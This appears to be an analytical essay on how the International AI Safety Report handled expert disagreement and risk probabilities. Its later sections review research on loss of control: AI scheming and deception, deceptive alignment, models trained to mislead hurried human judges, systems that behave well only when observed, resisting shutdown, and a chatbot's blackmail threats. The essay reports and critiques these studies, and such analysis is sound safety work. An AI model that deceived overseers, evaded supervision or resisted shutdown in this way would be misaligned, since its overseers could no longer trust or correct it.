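He also said that the unequal distribution of AI's benefits around the world and AI's effect on the environment deserved more space. The team at first acted on this by expanding the section on the environment from a page or two to about eleven pages in the first report, but dropped it when the scope narrowed in 2026. The note does not mention human rights or the report's tone. Bengio wrote that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him, and Seoighe's complaint about negativity appears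 directly after the note.

His most important criticism concerned the use of evidence. He wanted the next report to draw on more research, synthesise it better and, in some cases, be more explicit about how compelling individual studies were, given their methods. One of the writers' criteria for citing a source was whether it had been influential among scientists, which is a doubtful test because weak studies can be influential. Even good criteria for including a study don't tell a minister how far to trust it. Experts who disagree about a risk often disagree about how far to trust particular studies, so a report that cites a small experiment and a large one in the same way can obscure why they disagree.

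The first report met this goal unevenly, as its passage on fake content shows. The report describes the evidence on teaching people to recognise such content as mixed, and explains that the studies differ widely in setting and design. Shortly before this, it cites one study in which warning labels raised people's detection of deepfakes from 10.7% to 21.6%, but does not mention how many people took part or how the researchers tested them.

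## The first full report, January 2025: describing disagreement without probabilities

The first report has no appendix of differing views, so any disagreement among its 96 contributors had to go into the main text. Bengio's team usually described the rival views and the evidence behind each. They gave no probability for any of the severe risks and did not count how many experts held each view.

### The wording

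The International AI Safety Report stated the widest disagreements as ranges. For example, it said in its key findings that AI's capabilities could advance at any pace "from slow to extremely rapid" in the coming months and years. Almost any expert could agree with this because it rules out little except a standstill, but it is still useful to a minister who had been planning for only one pace.

The report also divided experts into groups without stating their sizes. For example, "some" thought severe risks were decades away, while "others" thought they might be only years away. On loss of control, it distinguished three such groups.

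The endnotes sometimes cite very few people for a view that the report attributes to a group. In the chapter on labour markets, the writers reported that "some economists" thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years. They cited two works for this, both by Anton Korinek, one with a co-author. For the "others", who did not expect a sudden change soon, they cited a single paper by Daron Acemoglu, who was also one of the report's senior advisers. Both men are prominent, and other economists surely agree with each of them, but readers can't tell from the sentence how many economists "some" refers to.

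Conditional statements let the writers be more definite. They wrote that if AI improves gradually over several decades, its effects on wages are more likely to be incremental, whereas rapid gains in reliability and autonomy could cause sudden wage declines within a decade. Ballantyne allows experts who work across fields to make if-then claims of this kind. An economist can defend the link between fast progress and falling wages without predicting how fast AI will progress.

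Many chapters also list evidence gaps. On current capabilities, for example, the writers noted that tests of AI often give different results when researchers repeat them on new data, and that nobody had a standard way to measure how much AI helps a person do a task, compared with existing tools. Experts who disagree about a danger can often agree on which measurement is missing, so these lists are probably the easiest part of the report for a research funder to use.

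The International AI Safety Report rarely claimed consensus. It reported broad agreement that the AI of the time could not yet escape human control, and broad agreement on a list of questions that researchers should study. It also described emerging agreement that people should judge open-weight models, which anyone can download, by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing alternatives. These points concern the present or how to study the subject, and the report found no such agreement on how dangerous AI would become.

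### The case of future capabilities

The chapter on capabilities in the coming years is the best example of the method. Its headline is again a range: AI could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", and both expert opinion and the available evidence support each possibility. The chapter does not define or rank these speeds, but the text under the headline breaks the disagreement into parts.

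The report began with the inputs to training. Computation was still growing at the pace the interim report had described, the amount of data was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and training methods were becoming about three times as efficient each year. If these trends continued, some models in 2030 would use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the largest models of 2023.

Several things could interrupt the growth. The largest training run of 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts of electricity. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, and developers might use up the internet's supply of human-written text by 2030. Some estimates suggested that limits on moving information between chips would make the largest runs impossible. Despite these obstacles, the International AI Safety Report concluded that growth at this pace was probably feasible until about 2030 if companies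 kept investing.

The report took no position on what all this computing power would achieve. People who expected a lot from it pointed to scaling laws, measured relationships between the resources used to train a model and its performance, for instance at predicting the next word of a text. These relationships had held while training computation grew by factors of a million to a billion. Larger scale had also fixed weaknesses in early language models such as GPT-1, which could rarely produce a coherent paragraph. On MATH, a set of mathematical problems ranging from school exercises to competition level, the best score rose from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% in 2024.

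Sceptics replied that scaling laws are only observations, and nothing guarantees that they will hold beyond the range researchers have measured. The laws also predict average performance much better than when a particular skill will appear. Some critics thought that deep learning, the technique behind all these models, could not produce common sense, an understanding of cause and effect or a grasp of the physical world, however much computing power developers used. If they were right, further progress would need new ideas, which are rare and hard to forecast and can take years to put into practice.

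The two sides also disagreed about what the test scores meant. Some developers had trained models on the answers to the tests. In one study, researchers inserted obviously irrelevant sentences into simple school mathematics problems, and the accuracy of a preview version of OpenAI's o1 model fell by 17.5%, which suggests that the model was partly matching familiar patterns. But AI systems had also reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems that were not in their training data. The writers pointed out that a model can both memorise and reason, so evidence of one doesn't disprove the other.

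Two newer developments supported those who were optimistic about progress. Developers had begun to let models use more computation on each problem by writing out intermediate steps, which might keep progress going even if larger training runs produced smaller and smaller gains. AI was also starting to help with AI research. In one set of experiments, AI agents beat expert human engineers at research tasks when both had two hours or less, but the humans won when given eight hours each.

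In the chapter, much of the dispute is about whether test scores carry over to real work. This diagnosis is more specific than the interim report's, and it suggests experiments that could settle the question.

The chapter is less helpful on how much weight each side deserves. The writers cited one source for the view that scaling could lead to broadly human-level AI and four for the critics, but citation counts are a poor guide to how many people hold a view. They also wrote that recent progress on widely used measures had often exceeded experts' expectations. That looks like a reason to lean towards the faster end of the range, yet they treated all three speeds alike in the headline.

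### The evidence dilemma

A government that has to act without knowing how fast AI will advance faces what Bengio's team called the **evidence dilemma**. AI can advance quickly enough for a risk to appear suddenly. The report gave the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk appears, the less time there is to respond, and the more valuable it is to have prepared. But while the evidence is incomplete, nobody can be sure that the risk will appear at all, and early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. A government that waits for proof may leave society unprepared or be too late to prevent the harm.

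The report described two partial solutions that companies and governments were developing. In one, a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears. In the other, a developer has to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it.

The dilemma allowed the team to discuss urgency in a report that could not recommend a policy. The interim report had appealed to the precautionary principle, which already favours one answer. The dilemma fits the mandate better because it presents a drawback on each side and leaves the answer to ministers.

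It still isn't perfectly neutral. The costs of acting early sound mild compared with the costs of waiting, and someone who worries that regulation would delay new medicines or protect large companies from competition would want those harms listed too. The writers partly corrected for this in the chapter on loss of control, where they told policymakers to also account for the costs of preparation.

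The dilemma also makes the missing probabilities more noticeable. In the simplest calculation, a safeguard that reliably prevents a harm is worth having if the probability of the harm, multiplied by the damage, exceeds the cost of the safeguard. If the damage would be 20 times the cost, the safeguard is worth having at any probability above 5%. Real decisions are more complicated, but a minister who has to choose will use some estimate of the probability, whether or not experts have supplied one.

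### Calibrated language at the IPCC

Climate scientists have a long-established way of writing about uncertainty. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. They describe two scales of calibrated language, meaning fixed verbal labels with stated definitions. The first is for likelihood:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
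|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The categories overlap, so an outcome that is very likely is also likely, and the boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. Authors can base a likelihood on statistics, models or expert judgement. They are not allowed to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

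The second scale rates confidence in a finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Authors first judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, then judge the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both. Confidence is not a probability, so a team may have high confidence that an outcome is unlikely if plenty of good evidence supports that finding. The scale became routine, and *ClimateX* (2023) uses sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment, with their confidence labels, to test how well language models can judge experts' confidence.

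Bengio's team used many of the same words without defining them. For instance, they called continued growth in computing power "likely feasible". In an IPCC report, "likely" means a probability of at least about 66%, but readers of the AI report have to guess. Mastrandrea and colleagues also mention evidence that people interpret such words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, which is a problem in a report about catastrophes.

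The IPCC's rules would not have forced the AI writers to give a probability of loss of control. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, IPCC authors should say so and not assign even a level of confidence. By the first report's own account, loss of control fits this description quite well. The writers could therefore defend giving no probability by the standards of the body that inspired the project.

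The summary terms might still have improved the report. Criminals certainly use AI-generated fakes for fraud and extortion, but the writers found no reliable statistics on how often. An IPCC author might have marked the first claim "robust evidence, high agreement" and the second "limited evidence". A minister could then have compared claims across chapters without interpreting phrases such as "evidence is mixed" each time.

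Calibrated language also has a drawback. Although Bommasani values it for letting authors report disagreement without forcing an artificial consensus, he observes that IPCC authors often prioritize the outcomes they expect, backed by numerical estimates, because they can agree on those. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so strictly seeking agreed numbers could leave those risks with little attention. Mastrandrea and colleagues tried to prevent this by encouraging authors to report on unlikely outcomes with severe consequences.

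They also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. Bengio could have asked his 96 contributors to do the same and published the range of their estimates. This would have shown how far apart the contributors were without committing anyone to a shared figure.

### The estimates that already existed

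Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had reported the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offering most of them $50. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. The respondents who agreed to be named included Bengio; Stephen Casper, one of the first report's writers; and Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to its panel.

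Each respondent answered a random selection of the questions. Three of these were about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity:

| Probability that respondents gave for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

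The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

In the table, the median answer to the second question is twice the median answer to the first. But the second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to disaster. Different people answered the two questions, but Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably explains most of the difference.

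Wording mattered even more when the team asked about dates. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date moved to 2116. Grace and colleagues admit that such effects cast doubt on the accuracy of even the combined answers. They add that their respondents are experts in AI, with no known skill at forecasting. In Ballantyne's terms, the respondents were also trespassing, since whether AI destroys humanity depends partly on what companies and governments do.

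The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to correct for some of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people: 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 "superforecasters", who had excellent records of short-term prediction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved others' forecasts.

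The two groups were still far apart on AI after months of argument with incentives. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. In a 2023 follow-up, the institute easily found both camps again and brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it.

The tournament has its own weaknesses. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, and skill at predicting the next year or two may not carry over to such a distant date. The tournament also had far fewer participants than Grace's survey, and they submitted their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The field had changed so much by January 2025 that those forecasts were out of date.

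Bengio's team made almost no use of this material. They cited Grace and colleagues in the chapter on loss of control, but only to support the statement that some researchers now expected highly capable AI sooner. They left out the survey's figures on extinction. Neither that chapter nor the one on future capabilities mentions the tournament.

### Whether to print a number

The closest the International AI Safety Report comes to explaining why it gives no probabilities is a remark in the executive summary that AI risk management lacks the quantitative risk estimates available in other safety-critical fields. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of many past fires, but no such record exists for advanced AI, so there is no base rate to start from.

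Six months earlier, two of the report's contributors had argued against such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that governments have to decide which speculative dangers deserve attention. But they think that forecasters who put probabilities on existential risk from AI are presenting guesses as measurements, so that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". A figure such as 5% looks like the product of a method, but its precision is false if a small change in the question can turn it into 10%.

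The choice of experts also affects the answer. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. This could mean that the arguments are convincing, or that people who are already worried choose to study the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. The more weight someone gives to specialists in AI risk over these experts, the higher the resulting estimate will be.

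In an extreme case in 2026, organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of Grace's first question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% in the original survey. The wording had changed slightly and AI had advanced since the original survey, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who attend such events are unusually worried.

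These are good reasons to distrust any single figure. They are weaker reasons for giving no information about how opinion is distributed, because a reader of the first report cannot tell a fringe view from a majority view. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Imagine two fields in which every expert puts the risk of some disaster at 1%, 10% or 60%:

| | Experts who say 1% | Experts who say 10% | Experts who say 60% | Mean | Median |
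|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 5.3% | 1% |
| Field B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 28.2% | 10% |

The mean for field A is 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 5.3%. For field B it is 0.20 × 1 + 0.40 × 10 + 0.40 × 60 = 28.2%. A writer could say of both fields that some experts consider the disaster very unlikely, some see a modest risk and some think it will probably happen. Going by the mean, a government that acts on risks above 10% would act only in field B, but it couldn't tell from that description which field it was in.

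The example also supports the critics of averages. No expert in field A gives the mean of 5.3% as an estimate, and more than half of that figure comes from the 5% of experts who say 60%. The mean in field B falls between two large camps and matches neither camp's view. But the shares in the table avoid this problem, and a survey can report them as easily as a mean.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, points out that stating probabilities also lets other people track which experts' predictions about AI come true. This is useful for questions that will soon be settled, such as when a model will pass a certain test, but much less so for human extinction, since nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it happened. The reply treats forecasts as an addition to scenarios and verbal descriptions,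 so a report can use all of them.

The writers were probably right not to endorse a probability of catastrophe, and wrong to leave out the evidence on what experts believed. They made claims about expert opinion throughout the report, and even a flawed measurement of that opinion supports such claims better than a few citations. They cited a survey of over 65,000 software developers to show how many used AI tools, so they did not object to surveys as such. They needed only one sentence saying that in a 2023 survey with a 15% response rate, between two-fifths and half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. Ministers would then have known that serious concern was neither a fringe position nor a consensus. Bengio's team did include forecasts in the second report.

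### The Chair's note on o3

The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI published early test results for a model called o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. The report's chapter on future capabilities was therefore out of date before the report was published in January.

Bengio responded by adding a two-page note before the key findings. He reported that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of the tests. He took the results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", and he thought that giving models more computing time on each problem might overcome some of their earlier limits. This was expensive, but he pointed to R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that costs were coming down.

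He wrote that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. Earlier improvements in AI's programming and scientific abilities had come with more evidence of danger from cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he thought the results also mattered for jobs, energy use and loss of control. But the same abilities could help defenders. OpenAI had not released the model, and nobody outside the company knew how it would perform on open-ended work. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the team wrote its assessments, and he presented the episode as an example of the evidence dilemma.

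Bengio also admits in the note that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought a breakthrough on one of the tests, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, was out of reach. A jointly written text could hardly have included this, because ninety-six people with different expectations cannot all have been surprised in the same way. The admission is useful evidence to a minister that a leading researcher who already worried about fast progress had still underestimated it.

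Because Bengio signed the note, he could also lean towards one end of the range that the joint text had left open, and he told readers that the newest evidence favoured the faster possibilities. The team put daggers beside the findings on the pace of progress and on the evidence dilemma to direct readers to his update. The update changed how people would read those passages without reopening a text that governments, advisers and companies had spent months reviewing.

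The drawback was that the update rested on Bengio's judgement of one company's test results. Sceptics could reasonably complain that the first thing a minister read was an interpretation by someone known for his warnings about AI. But they could see whose interpretation it was and discount it accordingly, which readers cannot do when a view is attributed to "some experts". Bengio gave no probabilities either. Progress did remain fast, but he had said only that it "may", so a slowdown would not have proved him wrong.

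## Loss of control in the first full report

Bengio's team wrote in the first report that the probability of losing control of AI was "particularly contested" compared with several other risks. Because the team gave no probabilities for severe risks, it could not show how large that disagreement was. It therefore broke the question into parts and reviewed the evidence on each.

### What the interim report had said

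In May 2024, Bengio's team described loss of control as a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even once they are clearly causing harm. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human oversight. The team expected a mix of social and technical causes, such as pressure to hand decisions to AI and weak methods for influencing how it behaves.

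The first full International AI Safety Report reported broad agreement that AI at the time posed no significant risk of loss of control. Experts disagreed about future systems. Some found loss of control implausible, some found it likely, and some saw "low-likelihood risks" that deserved attention because the harm could be severe. The report described this dispute as hard to resolve because there was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood or predicting when AI would have the necessary abilities.

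The January 2025 report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Control here means being able to oversee a system and to adjust or stop it when it misbehaves. The definition is stricter than the earlier one because it requires the loss to be hard to reverse, but looser because it no longer mentions harm, so a single harmless program that nobody could shut down would qualify.

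Both editions compare this case to computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. At the other extreme, some experts take seriously the possibility of humanity being marginalised or going extinct. The first report acknowledges that researchers had described the routes to such catastrophes only "in broad strokes".

### Active and passive loss of control

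Bengio's team divided loss of control into two kinds. In **passive loss of control**, people hand important decisions to AI and stop overseeing them. They may find the decisions too fast, complex or opaque to check, or they may trust the system. Competition can also lead companies or governments to delegate more than they would like.

In **active loss of control**, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves difficult to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed a system to do this, or it may happen unintentionally, which is the case researchers had paid most attention to.

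The chapter has one paragraph on passive loss of control, then focuses on the active kind on the grounds that people discuss it more. Near the end, it lists passive scenarios among the gaps in the evidence because so few researchers had studied them.

This is a reasonable choice for a team that reviews existing research, but it means ministers read about whichever danger interests AI safety researchers. Passive loss of control also requires much less of the technology. A system only has to be useful enough that people stop checking its work, and doesn't have to deceive anyone or break into a computer.

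The emphasis on active scenarios also affected how the team reported the experts' main point of agreement. In the chapter, experts agree that existing systems could not create a meaningful risk of *active* loss of control. The executive summary omits the word "active", so the consensus appears to cover loss of control in general. The chapter gives no evidence that experts also agreed that people were not already relying on AI too much.

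### Could AI systems undermine human control?

The International AI Safety Report says the likelihood of active loss of control depends mainly on whether future systems will be capable of undermining human control and whether any of them would do so. Active loss of control requires both, since a system able to evade its overseers might never do it.

On capabilities, the chapter lists ten that researchers had proposed as relevant:

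| Capability | What a system with it could do |
|---|---|
| Agent capabilities | Make and carry out plans, use tools and delegate tasks without supervision |
| Deception | Systematically cause people to believe false things |
| Scheming | Find ways to reach a goal that involve evading oversight |
| Theory of mind | Infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
| Situational awareness | Use information about itself, its setting and how people can modify it |
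| Persuasion | Convince people to believe or do something |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Copy itself and adjust how it does so to the circumstances |
| AI development | Modify itself or build more capable AI |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Develop and use cyberweapons |
| General research and development | Do research and create technology in many fields |

These terms describe only behaviour. A system can "scheme" in this sense without being conscious or thinking as a person does.

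Nobody knew which combination of these capabilities, if any, would be enough to cause a loss of control. The capabilities needed also depend on where a system is used. A system with access to a power grid needs less skill to cause trouble than one without it, and better safeguards raise the skill required. Some kinds of progress could make control easier, since AI can help people oversee other AI.

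The main new evidence came from o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI tested it, or paid others to test it, for all ten capabilities and found rudimentary forms of several. One outside organisation concluded that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple scheming. Bengio's team called the overall progress since the interim report "modest". They noted that researchers still lacked accepted tests for many of the capabilities and disagreed about how to interpret existing results.

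The chapter's most definite forecast depended on the pace of AI progress. If progress is extremely rapid, it is impossible to rule out that systems will develop the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years. If progress is slower, they are unlikely to do so within that time.

In the report's conditional, "unlikely" is a stronger claim than "impossible to rule out", which is compatible with a probability of 2% or 90%. A sceptic could welcome the stronger claim. The conditional also connects the dispute about loss of control to the more general one about the pace of AI, so an expert who expects steady progress has a reason not to worry about the next few years. But the report did not define the speeds of progress or rank them by likelihood, so a minister could accept the whole conditional and still not know which half applied.

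### Would they use these capabilities?

The International AI Safety Report warned that predictions about capabilities could not justify concern unless there was also reason to think that a system would use those capabilities against its overseers.

An AI system might escape human control because somebody wants it to. Some AI researchers believe that humanity should give way to superior machines, and the International AI Safety Report quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning as saying that "we should not resist succession". Other people might want to cause harm, or to protect a system from interference. Without adequate safeguards, one person with a sufficiently capable system might be able to tell it to resist all further instructions. The report found little research on preventing this and little evidence about how many people would try.

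The other reason is **misalignment**, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The report's example is an early version of a chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose a philosophy professor. Nobody had intended it to make these threats, which it could not carry out. Experts disagree about whether such failures are early signs of worse ones.

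Many researchers worry most about **deceptive alignment**, in which a misaligned system at first appears to behave well. Some experiments suggested that standard safety training can't easily find or remove such behaviour. But researchers had mainly studied it in artificial settings, for example by training a model to misbehave, so the experiments give little evidence of how often it would arise by itself.

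### Training that rewards the wrong thing

**Goal misspecification** is a mismatch between what developers want and what their training rewards. Many developers train AI with human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and developers train the first model to get high ratings from the second. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, the first model may learn to give such answers.

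As its main example, the first report describes a study in which people under time pressure gave feedback on an AI system's text summaries, and the summaries became more convincing and increasingly false. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the study it cites, did not involve summaries.

Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. They hired people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but the judges approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the question-answering task, and the share of wrong programs they accepted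 rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more persuasive evidence and wrote code that passed the judges' simple tests but failed more thorough ones.

So the time limits applied to the people who checked the models after training, and the training signals came from elsewhere. Programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, without any human feedback. The study therefore supports the report's general point about flawed rewards, but not its more specific claim that hurried feedback during training made a system deceptive. The report's mistake is in machine learning, where the project had the most expertise.

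Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later identified a more serious problem when they examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The second model, which gave the rewards, never saw the story at all, so it could reward an argument for being plausible but could not tell whether it was true.

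Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the model gain reward while getting less accurate. This doesn't completely refute the original study, because they did not repeat it with human judges. Part of the change may also have come from the newer model, since the original pattern was absent even when they put the main faults back. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

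The original researchers defend their design in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the re-analysis. They argue that many companies shorten texts to save computing power and that real people often can't check a long source. This fairly describes some training, but a model that cannot see the answer can do little except bluff, so the result is weak evidence about well-run training. Bengio's team could not have known this in January 2025.

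It is also uncertain whether goal misspecification will get worse. As AI takes on harder tasks, people will find its work harder to judge, and more capable systems sometimes exploit a faulty reward in more ways. But human feedback had already made models much less likely to produce offensive text, and AI tools were starting to help people give faster and more accurate feedback.

### The coin game

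A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call **goal misgeneralisation**. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an AI agent on a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

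The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which earned the same reward during training as seeking the coin, so the problem could not be detected from the reward.

The agent often touches the coin by accident, so its success rate is misleading. In a follow-up experiment reported in *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels without seeking it out, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%.

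Some of the evidence is reassuring. Langosco and colleagues found that the problem shrank greatly when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Another team repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. The first report cites both original studies and says more generally that more varied training usually reduces such errors.

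This remedy works if developers know what to vary. The report warns of a case where that is difficult because the system can tell whether anyone is watching. It compares this to a dog that has learned to stay off the sofa only while its owner is at home. Scolding the dog more often doesn't help, because the owner is present every time. In the same way, a system with enough situational awareness could learn to behave well only under supervision.

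The International AI Safety Report did not present this as a finding. It said that existing evidence revealed little about how likely this was, and that there was little evidence that goal misgeneralisation was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI. The coin-seeking agent was a small, narrow system, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it would be in a chatbot trained on a large part of the internet.

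### The mathematics of power-seeking

Some researchers argue mathematically that a capable system with the wrong goal would probably resist control. They reason that an overseer might interfere with almost any goal the system has, so avoiding the overseer would help the system achieve it. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. It would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

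As a simplified example of the mathematics, suppose a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among nine others. Its goal ranks the ten outcomes from best to worst. If every ranking is equally likely, being switched off comes first in one ranking out of ten. With the other 90% of goals, the system does better by staying on. If staying on led to 99 possible outcomes instead of nine, the share would rise to 99%.

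Bengio's team objected that some key models wrongly treat every way of generalising from training as equally likely. The 90% in the example is a share of possible goals, and it is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each one. Developers try hard to ensure that it isn't. If training made each ranking with "switched off" at the top 81 times as likely as each of the others, the chance that the system resists would fall from 90% to 10%. The real likelihoods are unknown and could make resistance likely or unlikely. To find out, researchers would need to understand how AI systems generalise, the problem the coin game illustrates.

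The writers also object that many of these models rely on the idea of a system's "goals", which researchers do not understand well and cannot observe directly in general-purpose AI. The coin game supports this objection too. Langosco and colleagues had to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour, which at first fitted both "move right" and "go to the wall at the end", though further tests favoured "move right". They also found that the part of the agent that chose its actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the intended goal. If the goal of a simple game-playing agent is this hard to identify, theorems about the goals of a large language model call for caution.

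The interim report also raised the objection about random goals and cited philosophical work by J. Dmitri Gallow suggesting that a random goal does not imply all of the feared behaviours. The first full report explains the mathematics more clearly but leaves out Gallow's objection. Both reports conclude that the results do not show that AI systems will resist control in practice, which seems right.

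### Three groups of experts

The first full report kept the interim report's three groups of experts, who found loss of control implausible, found it likely, or thought it deserved attention because of its severity. For the last group, it changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood". "Modest" sounds higher than "low", but the chapter does not explain whether opinion had shifted or "modest" was merely a better word.

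The first report's chapter also gives no sources for the three groups. The interim report had cited Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, for the view that there had been little progress towards the kind of AI that others feared, but the chapter does not cite him. It cites Kapoor and Narayanan, but only on the shortage of good tests for AI agents. The chapter has dozens of references that explain why someone might worry, but readers have to infer from its caveats why someone might find the idea implausible.

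The groups may also have different time periods in mind. The executive summary and the main text refer to the next several years, while the list of key points at the start of the chapter gives no period. Someone could find loss of control implausible by 2030 but likely by 2100.

Separating capabilities from their use should help with this, because people can reach the same estimate for opposite reasons. Imagine two experts who each put the chance of active loss of control in the next several years at 3%:

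| | Systems gain the capabilities | A system then uses them to escape control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Expert B | 5% | 60% | 3% |

Expert A expects powerful AI soon but trusts developers to keep it under control, and puts the chance of losing control at 5% if it arrives. Expert B doesn't expect such AI soon but thinks it would be dangerous, and puts that chance at 60%. If new results convinced both of them that the capabilities were 90% likely to arrive, Expert A's overall estimate would rise only to 0.90 × 5% = 4.5%, while Expert B's would rise to 0.90 × 60% = 54%. The report's three headings would have put both experts in the same group beforehand, so a minister could not have told from the report that one of them was about to move to a different group.

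The International AI Safety Report separates the question of whether AI systems will have the capabilities needed for loss of control from the question of whether they would use them. However, it does not say whether the experts who found loss of control implausible doubted the capabilities, the motive or both. The chapter's main advance on the interim report is that it shows which evidence bears on each doubt. Better tests of AI agents would help to settle the dispute about capabilities, and research on how training shapes behaviour would help with the dispute about use.

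Some disagreements fall outside both questions. One is about how people would respond. The interim report had traced disputes over severe risks partly to different expectations about what society would do to limit them. The first full report's chapter discusses safeguards mainly as a factor in how much skill a system would need, and it covers competition in a short paragraph. Another disagreement is about the consequences. Two people may agree that a system could escape control but disagree about whether this would resemble a computer virus or end humanity.

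The team also changed how it used a well-known public statement, signed by several hundred AI researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The interim report noted that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control. The first full report says that loss of control was among the concerns behind it. That may well be true of many signatories, but the interim report described more exactly what they had signed.

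### Which fields the chapter draws on

The discussion of capabilities relies on work in machine learning, much of it by companies. The writers marked four of the five sources for the ten capabilities as company work, including policy documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that commercial incentives might bias such evidence and said that independent tests would be especially valuable. Psychologists also study several of the capabilities, such as persuasion and theory of mind, and have long experience of how tests of the mind can mislead. The chapter touches on this only in a remark about disagreements over interpretation.

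The discussion of use combines machine learning with mathematics and some philosophy. The comparison with dogs comes from a study in a journal of comparative psychology. The paragraph on passive loss of control draws on research into **automation bias**, people's tendency to rely uncritically on automated recommendations. The International AI Safety Report cites two reviews of this bias, one from medical informatics and one from behavioural economics, but does not report how often people make this mistake or what reduces it. Including this would have given ministers something practical to use, since governments can decide how their own staff check automated recommendations.

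The largest gap is research on institutions. The interim report cited studies of automated decisions in government, criminal sentencing and the military, as well as an economist's work on the pressure to automate. The January chapter is better organised and more technical, but it cites none of this social science, even though the research bears directly on passive loss of control.

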